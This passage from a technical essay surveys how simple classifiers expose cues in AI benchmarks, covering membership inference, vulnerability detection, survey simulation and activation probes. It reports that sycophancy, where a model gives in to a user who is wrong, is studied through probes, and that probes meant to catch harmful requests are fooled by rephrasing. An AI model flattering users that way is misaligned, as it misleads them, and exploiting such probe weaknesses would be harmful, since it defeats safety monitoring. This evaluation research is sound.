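The filters removed questions that are easy to guess, so the drop in the blind scores is unsurprising. The difference between the scores with and without video is more informative. For the fine-tuned model, filtering increased it from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas deleting 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. The random deletion is needed as a control to tell whether the choice of questions mattered.

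The automated loop had some of the same effect. The difference grew to between 14.1 and 14.7 when the loop deleted 54% of the questions and worked within each question type. It did no better than random deletion when it deleted 19.5% and ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical ones together.

The benefit also depended on the model. Apart from the fine-tuned model, only Cambrian-S, a model specialised in spatial reasoning, showed a large increase in the difference, from 19.2 to 26.0. For the other five models, the difference grew by at most 2.2 points, and for one of them it shrank slightly. Those five had lower blind scores on the full benchmark, so they probably relied less on the cues.

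As a check, the researchers pruned MMMU, where training had yielded almost nothing. Deleting the 100 questions with the largest gains changed one model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random deletions.

Deleting questions changed the mix of skills the benchmark tests, because the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Cues also remain, since fine-tuning still raised the blind score on the reduced benchmark by 11.7 points. The researchers did not repeat the stress-test on the reduced benchmark, and they acknowledge that pruning may have created new typical answers.

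The choice of classifier also affects which questions are deleted. In one comparison, Qwen2-7B selected 200 questions for deletion and the random forest selected 1,000. The two sets shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. A benchmark that has passed an audit with one classifier may therefore still contain many questions that another would select for deletion.

### Correcting the generator

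A designer who controls the generator can change it and produce new items instead of shrinking the benchmark. The first step is to find where the cue enters. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) does this for items that contain the results of several software tools. It trains a separate logistic regression on the words in each tool's results and compares each score with that of a classifier given the whole item. If one tool's results predict the label nearly as well as the whole item does, the designer knows which part of the generator to inspect.

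*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator designed from the start to prevent cues. Its 7,800 items test decisions such as whether a product meets a customer's requirements, and most belong to groups whose items differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, the price with shipping must be below 500.84 Swedish kronor. A shipping fee of 24.03 brings the total to 500.83, so the answer is yes, while a fee of 24.05 brings it to 500.85, so the answer is no. The two items otherwise match, so they have the same length and nearly all the same words.

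The usual simple classifiers fail on these items. Zhuang and colleagues tried classifiers based on word counts, length, number of lines and the answer options alone. On the eight types of yes-or-no item, all of these scored between 45.7% and 52.7%.

Simple strategies that use only part of the content still worked on some tasks. For items about whether a call to a software tool is valid, checking only the call's format gives the correct answer 91.7% of the time. In the first version of a room-booking task, 60% of the "no" items at the two harder levels failed a check of opening hours, seats or equipment, so a model could reject them without comparing the booking with any others. The designers changed the program to reduce that share to 30% at one level and 15% at the other.

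Word counts can't reveal a strategy like that, because it requires comparing the request with the room's details. A researcher would first have to think of the partial check, and could then write a short program to perform it and give the result to a random forest as a feature. Adding several such checks would show how well they work together.

Generating new items from an unchanged program would not expose a cue in that program, because the new items would contain it too. Zhuang and colleagues drew 4,200 new items from seven of their generators and found almost the same ranking of models, but this result does not rule out such cues.

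The groups also allow stricter scoring, where a model gets credit only for answering every item in a group correctly. A model that relies on a cue shared by both items in a pair gives the same answer twice, so it can get half the items right and still score zero on the pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answering without written reasoning, got 52.7% of the items right but only 14.3% of the groups. GLM-5.3, with a small amount of reasoning, got 91.7% of the items and 82.2% of the groups.

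## Classifiers with no access to what the score should depend on

Some tests are meant to measure what a method can extract from a particular source, such as a trained model or the rest of a program. A no-access baseline is run on the same test without that source, so its score can't depend on the source, whatever the baseline is able to compute. But a high score is surprising only if the answer could not legitimately come from anywhere else, and tests vary greatly in how far this is true.

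### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means working out, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in its training data. Texts that were in the training data are members, and the others are non-members. Researchers call the methods attacks because they could expose private records. The same methods could also help a publisher show that a developer had trained on its books, or help a benchmark designer check whether test items had leaked into the training data.

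The simplest attack uses the model's loss. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of −log(probability) over the text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker guesses that texts with a low loss are members. Among later refinements, Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, and ratio attacks compare the loss with a second model's, since some texts are easy for any model to predict.

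A proper evaluation would divide a set of texts at random, train a model on one part and hold out the rest. Few researchers can afford to train a large model for this purpose, so from 2023 many assembled test data for models that had already been trained. They took members from sources that developers commonly use, and non-members from the same sources but published after the model's training data ended. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members from pages dating from 2023 or later.

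A classifier can separate those two groups by checking for "2023". An attack can detect the same difference indirectly, because a model usually predicts text about later events less accurately.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024, *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*) tested eight membership inference benchmarks with "blind" attacks that never use the model. One attack extracts the dates from a text and calls it a member if they are all before 2023. On WikiMIA, it caught 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, a blind bag-of-words classifier caught 94.7%, and the best published attack, which used a model, caught 43.2%. Blind attacks also beat the best published results on the other seven benchmarks, though on three of them by less than one percentage point.

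Some of the cues were less obvious than dates. One benchmark used books from Project Gutenberg, and its designers had matched members and non-members by original publication date. But Project Gutenberg had added the non-members later, after changing the standard text at the front of its files. For example, a link that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". A blind attack that used short sequences like these identified 55.1% of members at a 1% error rate, compared with 18.8% for the best published attack. In a benchmark of image captions, software had translated the non-members into English, so they lacked the stray Cyrillic letters and unusual spaces found in some members.

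Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently found the same problem using a random forest. It had 500 trees, each at most two splits deep, and its features were counts of the words that appeared in at least 5% of the training documents. It could separate members from non-members in all six data sets they examined, two of which came from Meeus's own earlier work:

| Data set | AUC of the random forest | Some of the most predictive words |
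|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (128-token extracts) | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Gutenberg, without the first and last 10% | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| Research papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
| StackMIA (questions and answers) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |
| ArXivMIA (abstracts of papers) | 0.596 | training, github |

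At least ten new attacks had relied on data collected in this way.

The blind classifiers had an advantage over many of the attacks because they were trained on labelled members and non-members. Their scores are still informative, because if both groups came from the same distribution, a blind classifier could beat an AUC of 0.5 only by luck. A clearly higher score shows that the texts differ in some way that has nothing to do with the model, so an attack's score could come from that difference, from memorisation or from both.

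A text's date is good evidence about membership, since no model can have trained on an article written after its training ended. But the date isn't evidence that the model has revealed anything, which is what these attacks are meant to detect. The blind results also don't show that models fail to memorise because, as Meeus and colleagues point out, no attack can do noticeably better than a nearly perfect baseline, even on a model that has memorised a great deal.

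### Splits that leave a blind classifier nothing to find

A sound split assigns texts to the training data at random. The Pile, a large public collection of text, has a randomly chosen test set that the developers of some open models, including Pythia, left out of training. On seven parts of the Pile, the random forest's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

Even with a random split, non-members can overlap heavily with the training data. In the Pile, an average of 32.5% of the 7-grams in non-member Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in non-member GitHub code. A model may therefore have been trained on most of the text in a "non-member". The MIMIR benchmark removes the non-members that overlap most, but this can reintroduce cues that distinguish members from non-members. With mild filtering, Meeus and colleagues got AUCs close to 0.5 on everything except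 GitHub code (0.679). With stricter filtering, they got AUCs between 0.54 and 0.86, probably because the filter removes ordinary texts and leaves unusual ones, which a classifier can recognise.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the order in which a model saw its training texts. The developers of some open models publish that order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developers removed duplicates and shuffled the data before training, so chance decided which texts came before a given checkpoint. Texts the model had seen by that checkpoint are members, and texts scheduled for later in the same pass through the data are non-members. For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000 and took non-members from the next 1,500 steps.

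They then looked for leftover cues by training logistic regression, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network on four representations of the text. For each representation, the best of the three had an AUC between 0.490 and 0.505. The shuffling already gives a reason to expect no cues, so the classifiers only check that nothing went wrong.

This method requires the developer to publish the training data, their order and the checkpoints, and most developers do not. For other models, Meeus and colleagues suggest an approximation that compares texts from just before and just after the training cutoff date. With research papers from February and March 2023, the forest's AUC was only 0.534. However, the papers from the two months still differed. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model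 that OpenAI released that month, or a formatting command for a conference whose deadline fell that month.

### What remains of the attacks

Most of the attacks' success disappears on sound splits. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven of them against a Pythia model on the mildly filtered version of MIMIR, excluding GitHub, and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. On the checkpoint split, six attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 against Pythia models of various sizes, and none was significantly better than guessing.

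Attacks can still work when a model has memorised a text strongly. The best attack had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the random forest, on artificial sequences that researchers had planted 1,000 times each in the training data of the model CroissantLLM. Wang and colleagues also mention a more recent, stronger attack that succeeded on ordinary training data. They did not have the resources to test it because it requires training many additional models for comparison.

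In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) repeated the blind tests in August 2026. On WikiMIA, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.970. On MIMIR, a classifier that detects dates scored 0.556, which Maricato takes as confirmation that the split is clean. But bag of words scored 0.646 on the same split, so the wording of members and non-members still differs. GitHub code may be part of the reason, since the earlier random forest found cues in it. Maricato also tested attacks that have the model continue the start of a text and compare its output with the real continuation. Adding the best of these signals to the bag-of-words classifier raised the AUC by only 0.009, which was not statistically significant.

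A model may have memorised a few texts word for word even if an average over all texts doesn't show it. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile's training data that contained an email address or telephone number, gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 of the documents, the model reproduced the exact address or number, but did not do so when given preceding text from another document. A classifier with no access to the model could not have produced these addresses and numbers.

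The control rules out addresses the model repeats everywhere, but not ones it could guess from a name and an employer in the preceding text. A comparison with a model that had never trained on the document would rule those out too. Still, 19 of the 83 were telephone numbers, which are much harder to guess. An attack can therefore be useless on average while the model exposes some people's details.

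### Vulnerable code without its context

Researchers who train models to find security flaws usually ask whether a single function (a named block of code) contains a flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found that 88% of 81 papers in leading journals and conferences put the question this way. They argue that the question usually can't be answered. One of their examples is a function that divides by a number supplied by another part of the program. The program can crash if that number can be zero, but the same function has no flaw if the rest of the program always checks the number first.

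Two security researchers checked how often classifying a function requires information from outside it. They reviewed 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three popular data sets. They judged 151 to be truly vulnerable, and needed outside information to make that judgment every time. They also tried to invent surrounding programs that would make 90 functions labelled secure vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. On these figures, more than 90% of functions can't be classified with certainty in isolation.

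These benchmarks withhold the context from every model, so a very high score is suspicious even before anyone trains a simple classifier. What the simple classifier adds is a possible explanation. Risse and colleagues trained gradient boosting on word counts alone, and it took 30 minutes on a laptop. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that have the label "vulnerable") and recall (the share of functions with that label that the classifier flags) in the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of functions labelled vulnerable, which gives the baseline in the third column:

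| Data set | Labelled vulnerable | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | F1 of the best published model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.622 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.48 |

BigVul is the clearest case. In a sample of 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable, only 39 were. Most of the others had changed in the same security patch for some other reason, such as passing along an extra value that the repaired function now needed. If that share holds across the data set, a perfect detector of vulnerable functions would have a recall of 39% and an F1 of at most about 0.56. A classifier using word counts and the best published model both score far above that, so much of what they predict can't be vulnerability. Perhaps they predict which functions a security patch tends to change.

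On Devign, word counts and the best published model have similar F1 scores, but flagging everything as vulnerable scores higher than word counts and nearly as high as the best model. Accuracy is more informative because the labels are almost balanced. Always answering "secure" would be about 52% accurate, compared with 63.2% for word counts and 67.6% for the best published model. Word counts achieve most of the best model's improvement over always answering "secure", but both improvements are small.

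On DiverseVul, word counts are hardly better than flagging everything. Vulnerable functions are just as rare in BigVul, so their rarity can't be the whole reason. Risse and colleagues suggest that DiverseVul may have fewer cues to exploit, but warn that their result doesn't prove it. The best model's 0.48 could come from cues in the code's structure that word counts miss, or from real signs of risk. Duplicates might also explain some of the difference between data sets. Earlier researchers found many repeated functions in data of this kind, and some copies may be in both the training and test sets.

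Risse and colleagues call such cues the only plausible explanation for good performance on these benchmarks. This claim is convincing for a score of 0.96 but too strong for modest scores, because a function can be informative even when it can't be classified for certain. Code that divides by an unchecked number is riskier than code that never divides, and a human reviewer would be right to look at it first. Some words are also typical of risky operations, such as copying memory, so even word counts may provide a little legitimate evidence.

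Supplying the rest of the program would make the question answerable, but a model could ignore the added code and keep using the same cues. One alternative that Risse and colleagues propose is to require a test case that exploits the flaw, which no classifier based on word counts could produce.

### Probes and text-only baselines

A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Researchers use probes to detect things like harmful requests and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They often take a probe's success as evidence that the model represents what the probe detects.

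The matching baseline has access to the text but not to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds one by training logistic regression on the same folds as the probe, with TF-IDF weights in place of the activations. These weights give each word one number, which depends on how often the word occurs in the prompt and is lower for words that most prompts contain.

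A high score for this baseline means less than it does in membership inference. Apart from clues like its date, an article contains nothing to show whether a developer trained on it, but a request for help building a bomb is harmful because of its content, which anyone can read. The model computes its activations from the text, so in Shannon's sense they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. They can only make that information easier for a simple classifier to use, as decryption does in Xu and colleagues' theory. If word counts match a probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model represents more than the words, but the words may be good evidence of the property.

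Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison for harmful requests. Each of their data sets combined harmful requests from one source with harmless ones from another. On held-out requests from the same two sources, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes, using single words and short word sequences, was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The sources differ in style as well as harmfulness, so either kind of classifier could do well without detecting harm.

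The comparison alone can't show which of these the probes had learned, but further tests point fairly clearly to phrasing. The researchers had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased some of them so that they no longer followed the typical phrasing of harmful requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also missed most harmful requests from two sources they had not been trained on, catching between 0% and 43%.

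### Sycophancy in the wording

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a similar control on conversations in which a user rejects the model's previous answer and the model either gives in or holds its position. In the factual conversations, the user had made a false claim. In the others, the user had expressed a strong opinion. The text-only baseline was a TF-IDF classifier trained on the model's responses. These were the AUCs:

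| Model and type of conversation | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The high text-only scores are unsurprising, since a response that begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" is plainly sycophantic. Baez and colleagues conclude that the activations, particularly Llama's, hold a little more information than the words do. The gap of 0.08 for Llama's opinion conversations supports that. The gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 for Gemma are too small to mean much, even averaged over five random splits, because each test set had only about 100 conversations. A better text classifier might close part of the Llama gap.

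### When activations add something

Activations should have a clearer advantage over word counts when meaning depends on how words combine, as in "not good". A language model has already combined the two words by the time a probe receives its activations, whereas a classifier that counts single words treats them separately.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) provides some evidence of this. The task was to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. TF-IDF scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial token representations, before the model had combined them, scored 54.5%. A probe on the eleventh layer, after the model had combined them repeatedly, scored 63.6%. The extra nine points therefore come from the model's processing, not from the use of a probe.

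*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this reasoning into a rule by counting a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the majority baseline and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. It reports the difference between the probe's peak score and the stronger of the two baselines. This difference depends on how good the text classifier is, and it can be too large if researchers try a probe on every layer and report the one that happens to do best on the test items. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids selecting on the test items by choosing the layer within the training folds.

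*Why2Speak* also shows why a text-only baseline should receive the same text as the model. Its probes predict whether a model will decide to act or abstain. They did only modestly better than TF-IDF on the prompt before the model reasoned about the decision, but much better than it afterwards. The paper concludes that information about the decision emerges during reasoning. That is plausible, but the baseline did not receive the reasoning the model had written by then. If that reasoning states the decision, TF-IDF could detect it too. Showing that the activations contain more than the text does would require a baseline that includes the reasoning.

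### Benchmarks that cannot test a probe

Sometimes a text-only baseline scores so well using only part of the text that the benchmark provides no evidence about a probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) examines detectors that judge whether a conversation breaks a given rule, and finds this problem in four of seven public benchmarks. On one of them, SafePyramid, a TF-IDF classifier that received the rule but not the conversation had an AUC of at least 0.90 at every level of difficulty, because some rules were labeled "broken" much more often than others. The rule alone can't show whether someone broke it, so the inference here is nearly as strong as in membership inference. On pairs of items with the same rule and opposite labels, the AUC fell to exactly 0.5.

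Matched pairs are a harder test, but a classifier can still do well on them without activations. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that TF-IDF classifiers trained on a broad collection of risky and safe text had AUCs between 0.976 and 0.987 on that kind of data, but only 0.535 to 0.567 on closely matched pairs. When the training data included other matched pairs, text-only classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets of pairs. The paper compares these classifiers with activations from three models on only one set, where the activations added nothing measurable.

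## When a simple model earns its score

A simple model can match or beat a large one even when the benchmark is sound. Some tasks call for statistical prediction, which simple classifiers do well. On others, the simple model happens to have the right form for the problem, or the large model does badly.

### Predicting survey answers

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, which is cheaper than questioning people. To test the method, they give a model a description of a real person, have it predict that person's answer to a question, and compare the prediction with the real answer.

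Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, did this with Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which questioned 94,278 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. The language models received 35 characteristics of each person, such as age, religion and country, and predicted the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. The best two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, were right 71% of the time on a sample of 384 people. Random forests, one for each question, scored 71.58% on the same people after training on 1% of the survey, 73.40% after training on 5% and 74.93% after training on 95%.

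The task is to predict opinions from personal characteristics. Learning from data how the two are related is a legitimate way to do that, so the forests did not need a shortcut. Their scores would be a problem only for someone who cited the 71% as evidence that a language model understands the people it imitates.

Newer studies mostly agree. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Taiwanese election survey and included each person's answers to 28 other questions. A random forest trained on about 960 people scored 58.3%, and the best of three open language models scored 52.1%. The paper notes that this is roughly 90% of the forest's accuracy, but always giving the most common answer scores 46.6%, which is 80% of it. The language model beat that baseline by 5.5 points and the forest beat it by 11.7.

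In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models simulate people's answers to opinion questions from demographic information alone. None beat a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The comparison also showed that the models exaggerate how much group membership determines opinion. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

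The best result for a language model comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, whose revised version tests Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans as well as survey answers, and it matched gradient-boosted trees that had more of the survey answers but no interviews. These are the main comparisons:

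| Study and survey | Simple model | Best language model without training on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sinacola and colleagues, World Values Survey | 74.9% (forest) | 71% |
| Ku and colleagues, Taiwan | 58.3% (forest) | 52.1% |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, United States | 62.2% (logistic regression) | 58.9% |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, World Values Survey | 38.8% (lookup table) | 27.7% |
| Park and colleagues, United States | 72.6% (boosted trees) | 72.8% |

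### How predictable people are

Two people with the same recorded characteristics can give different answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) attributes this to individual differences that the data leave out and to day-to-day variation within the same person. If 75% of the people with a certain profile answer yes, the best prediction for all of them is yes, which is right 75% of the time. A random forest and a language model that both make this prediction will get the same score, even if they have nothing else in common.

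D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, express the limit with a standard formula. If Y is a person's answer on a numerical scale and X is the person's recorded characteristics, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

A model can predict the first term on the right, which is the variation between the average answers of people with different characteristics, but not the second, which is the variation among people with the same characteristics. In their European survey about attitudes to AI, the forest's predictions of general attitudes had a correlation of 0.52 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 27% of the variation. The predictions of the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a correlation of 0.40 and accounted for about 16%.

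D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call their forest's score a reference and not a theoretical upper bound, since another method might find patterns that the forest missed. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) less cautiously treats a forest's score as the limit. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a language-model simulator beat a statistical model at predicting how answers to new questions would be distributed. Its predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.045 from the real distribution, compared with 0.051 for the statistical model.

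Another possible reference point is how consistently people answer. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A model can exceed this rate, so it isn't a strict ceiling either. A person who answers yes on 90% of occasions agrees with their own earlier answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes for that person will be right 90% of the time.

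A model also scores higher on accuracy if it always predicts the most likely answer. If 60% of similar people say yes, always predicting yes is right 60% of the time. Predicting yes for a random 60% of them gives a realistic mix of answers but is right only 52% of the time. A language model asked to imitate people may lose accuracy by varying its answers like this. In the European survey, the forest's predictions of general attitudes varied about half as much as the real answers, while GPT-4.1 mini's varied 85% as much. The forest had smaller errors, but a researcher who wanted a realistic spread of opinion would do better with GPT-4.1 mini.

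### A simple model with the right form

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests language models on randomly drawn artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings of the letters a, b and c. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between three states as it reads a string, determines which strings belong to it.

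In one task, the model sees a string with a 1 or 0 after each letter to show whether the string so far belongs to the language. If the language is all strings with an even number of a's, for example, "abca" becomes "a0b0c0a1". The model has to predict the last digit of a 30-letter string. In the other task, it sees 30 strings from the language and has to complete a new one so that it belongs too.

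The baselines were n-gram models. To predict the next digit, a 6-gram model takes the last five characters, finds where they occurred earlier in the sequence, and copies whatever usually came next. If they have not occurred before, it tries the last four, and so on. These were the results:

| Method | Predicting the digit | Completing the string |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every possible automaton | 96.4% | 100.0% |
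| 6-gram | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Best language model | 88.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told how the languages work | 96.7% | 87.5% |

The n-gram models used only the examples in the prompt. Their advantage was that they were programmed to look for recurring patterns, whereas a language model had to work out what kind of problem it faced. GPT-5 matched the exhaustive search at predicting digits once the prompt described the automaton, so its main difficulty was recognising the structure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely new language problems, which seems too strong given that result.

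An n-gram model can't solve every problem of this kind because it keeps no record of the automaton's state, so a score of 93% would not show that a language model could infer the automaton. But the language models scored lower, so the baseline reveals a weakness in the models, not an inflated score. The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the result may not hold for the models of late 2026. There are only 78,786 three-state automata of this kind, so a model that can run code could try them all.

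Much of the string-completion task can be solved without looking at the string to be completed. A baseline that ignores that string and adds an ending common in the examples scores 84.7%, more than any language model that wasn't told how the languages work. In many of these languages, any string with one of certain endings belongs to the language, so adding such an ending is a valid solution.

### Below the majority baseline

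In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, scored 11.2% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. Always giving each task's most common correct answer scores 13.1%, and picking at random from a task's correct answers scores 8.8%.

As on RELIC, the model had little success that a shortcut could explain. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the majority baseline takes the most common answers from the answer key, which the model never saw. The low average may also hide some ability, since the model did significantly better than the majority baseline on three of the 23 tasks.

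The baseline is most useful for judging improvements. Training on generated puzzles raised the score to 14.3%, a relative gain of about 27%. The new score is only 1.2 points above the majority baseline, although the number of tasks on which the model clearly beat the baseline rose from three to seven.

### How much the labels are worth

The random forests in the World Values Survey study were trained on the answers of up to about 89,000 people, while the language models were given none of those answers for training. A classifier learns from labelled items how common each answer is, which features matter and how the benchmark's labels separate similar answers. A zero-shot model has to infer all of this from the question or its earlier training.

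One way to measure this advantage is to train the language model too. With interviews and survey answers in its prompt, the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 69.0% in Park and colleagues' study. After fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions, it scored 75.2% with the same inputs, so the labels added 6.2 points. The forest's lead in Taiwan was also 6.2 points. The surveys differ, but the labels alone could account for a lead of that size. Ku and colleagues' prompts already included how common each answer was, but this was not enough to close the gap.

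Another way is to use a baseline that doesn't train on other people's answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave models some of a person's survey answers and had them predict the rest. Their baseline uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to pick the answer closest to something the person has already said. Three recent language models beat it on a survey about automated vehicles, but did no better than it on a survey about light electric vehicles when only 20% of the answers were known.

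Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the language models then relied on similarity between questions, as the baseline does. But every method did poorly in that condition, so they may all have had too little information. The automated-vehicle data are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

A trained forest and a zero-shot language model can get equal scores for several reasons. Both may use the same cue, or both may have reached the highest accuracy possible when some answers are unpredictable. If the scores are low, perhaps neither has learned much. The language model may also have the target capability but make mistakes on hard items, while the forest makes mistakes where its cues fail. In that case, two models with 85% accuracy could be wrong about entirely different items.

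A flawed benchmark is still flawed however the model was trained. But a forest's high score casts more doubt on a model fine-tuned on similar problems than on a zero-shot model, because the fine-tuned model had the same chance to learn the cue as the forest and the zero-shot model had much less.

### Learning curves

A random forest's score depends on how many labelled items the researcher had for training. A learning curve shows the forest's held-out score at different training-set sizes, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 items. The size at which the curve reaches the language model's score is the number of labelled items the forest needs to match it.

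In the World Values Survey study, random forests trained on 1% of the survey, about 940 people, had already caught up with the best language models. On these questions, the language models' knowledge was therefore no more useful than about 940 labelled respondents. Increasing the training data from 5% to 95% of the survey raised the forests' score by only 1.5 points, so they had probably learned nearly all they could from the 35 characteristics.

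The shape of the curve also gives clues about the benchmark. A forest that gets nearly everything right after training on 50 items has probably learned one strong rule, such as a length cut-off. A curve that is still rising after thousands of items suggests that there are many weak cues, or that larger training sets contain more near-copies of test items. A curve that levels off well below 100% may mean that the answers are partly unpredictable or that the features leave out something important. None of these shapes shows whether the forest learned a surface cue or a proper solution.

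The fairest comparison gives the language model the same labelled items as the simple model, either through fine-tuning or in its prompt, and plots each model's score against the number of examples. Gupta and colleagues did this with one small language model, increasing the number of examples from 30 to 600. The language model improved on both tasks but never beat the best simple method. At completing strings, it never reached the 4-gram model. At predicting digits, it overtook the 5-gram model and roughly matched the 6-gram model, but by then n-gram models with longer patterns were ahead.

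### Changing the generator

To test whether the forest has learned a cue or a solution, a researcher can change how the generator chooses examples without changing what makes an answer correct. In the reachability puzzles described earlier, the new version might give yes and no puzzles the same number of rules. The researcher then tests the forest on the new puzzles without retraining it.

If only the forest's score collapses, the forest was relying on patterns specific to the old generator, and the large model was not relying on the same ones. If both scores fall, the two models may share a cue, or the new puzzles may be harder. Comparing the puzzles' difficulty, for example by counting the steps in each solution, helps to separate these explanations. If neither score falls, the forest's rule may be a real part of the task, or the new puzzles may still contain the cue. Changing the generator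 can lower scores substantially, as it did when researchers tested BERT on problems from SimpleLogic's other generator.

Retraining the forest on the new puzzles answers a different question. If its score recovers, the new generator has cues of its own.

New items also test whether a zero-shot model memorised the old ones. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested language models on constructing automata for familiar and new problems, and concluded that their success came mainly from memorisation. Some of the new problems were deliberately complex, so lower scores on those could also reflect difficulty. Pairs of familiar and new problems with similar structure provide better evidence of memorisation.

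### Tasks that a small tree always solves

If a small decision tree is right about every valid item, including those outside the sample, it is a correct method for the task. For example, a benchmark called "arithmetic reasoning" might ask only whether long numbers are even. Checking the last digit always works, so the task requires no further arithmetic, even if some people solve it by dividing the number by two.

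Other tasks rule out a small tree. One example is deciding whether the letters of a 30-letter string add up to a multiple of three, where a, b and c stand for 0, 1 and 2. Changing any one letter of a qualifying string disqualifies it, so a tree that tests one letter at a time has to check all 30 before it can classify a string as qualifying. It would need a separate final group for each of the 3²⁹ qualifying strings, or about 69 trillion. A small tree could do the task only if someone supplied the sum as a feature.

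A tree with a perfect held-out score may still make mistakes on other items. If it gets 1,000 random items right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of items, at 95% confidence). This bound applies only to items from the same generator. A tree that counts rules might correctly classify every puzzle a program produces but misclassify many that a person could write. To show that it works on all valid items, you need a proof, or you need to check every item if there are few enough.

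Even when a simple rule always works, finding it may take more ability than using it. The tree learned from labelled examples that the last digit decides whether a number is even. Someone given only the definition of an even number would have to work that out. A zero-shot test could therefore measure the ability to discover a rule, but only if the model hadn't already learned it in training. Nearly every language model has been trained on text that includes the rule that even numbers end in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

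## Whether the large model uses the same cues

A classifier can learn a cue that a large language model never uses. For example, Qwen3-4B picked up many of the cues in MMLU-Pro's options only after fine-tuning. Chandak and colleagues add that a model able to exploit the options won't necessarily do so when it also has the question.

Several kinds of experiment test whether a model uses the cues. Comparing which items the classifier and the model get right gives the weakest evidence. Withholding the question or the options gives better evidence, and changing items so that the cue points to the wrong answer gives the best.

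### Comparing results item by item

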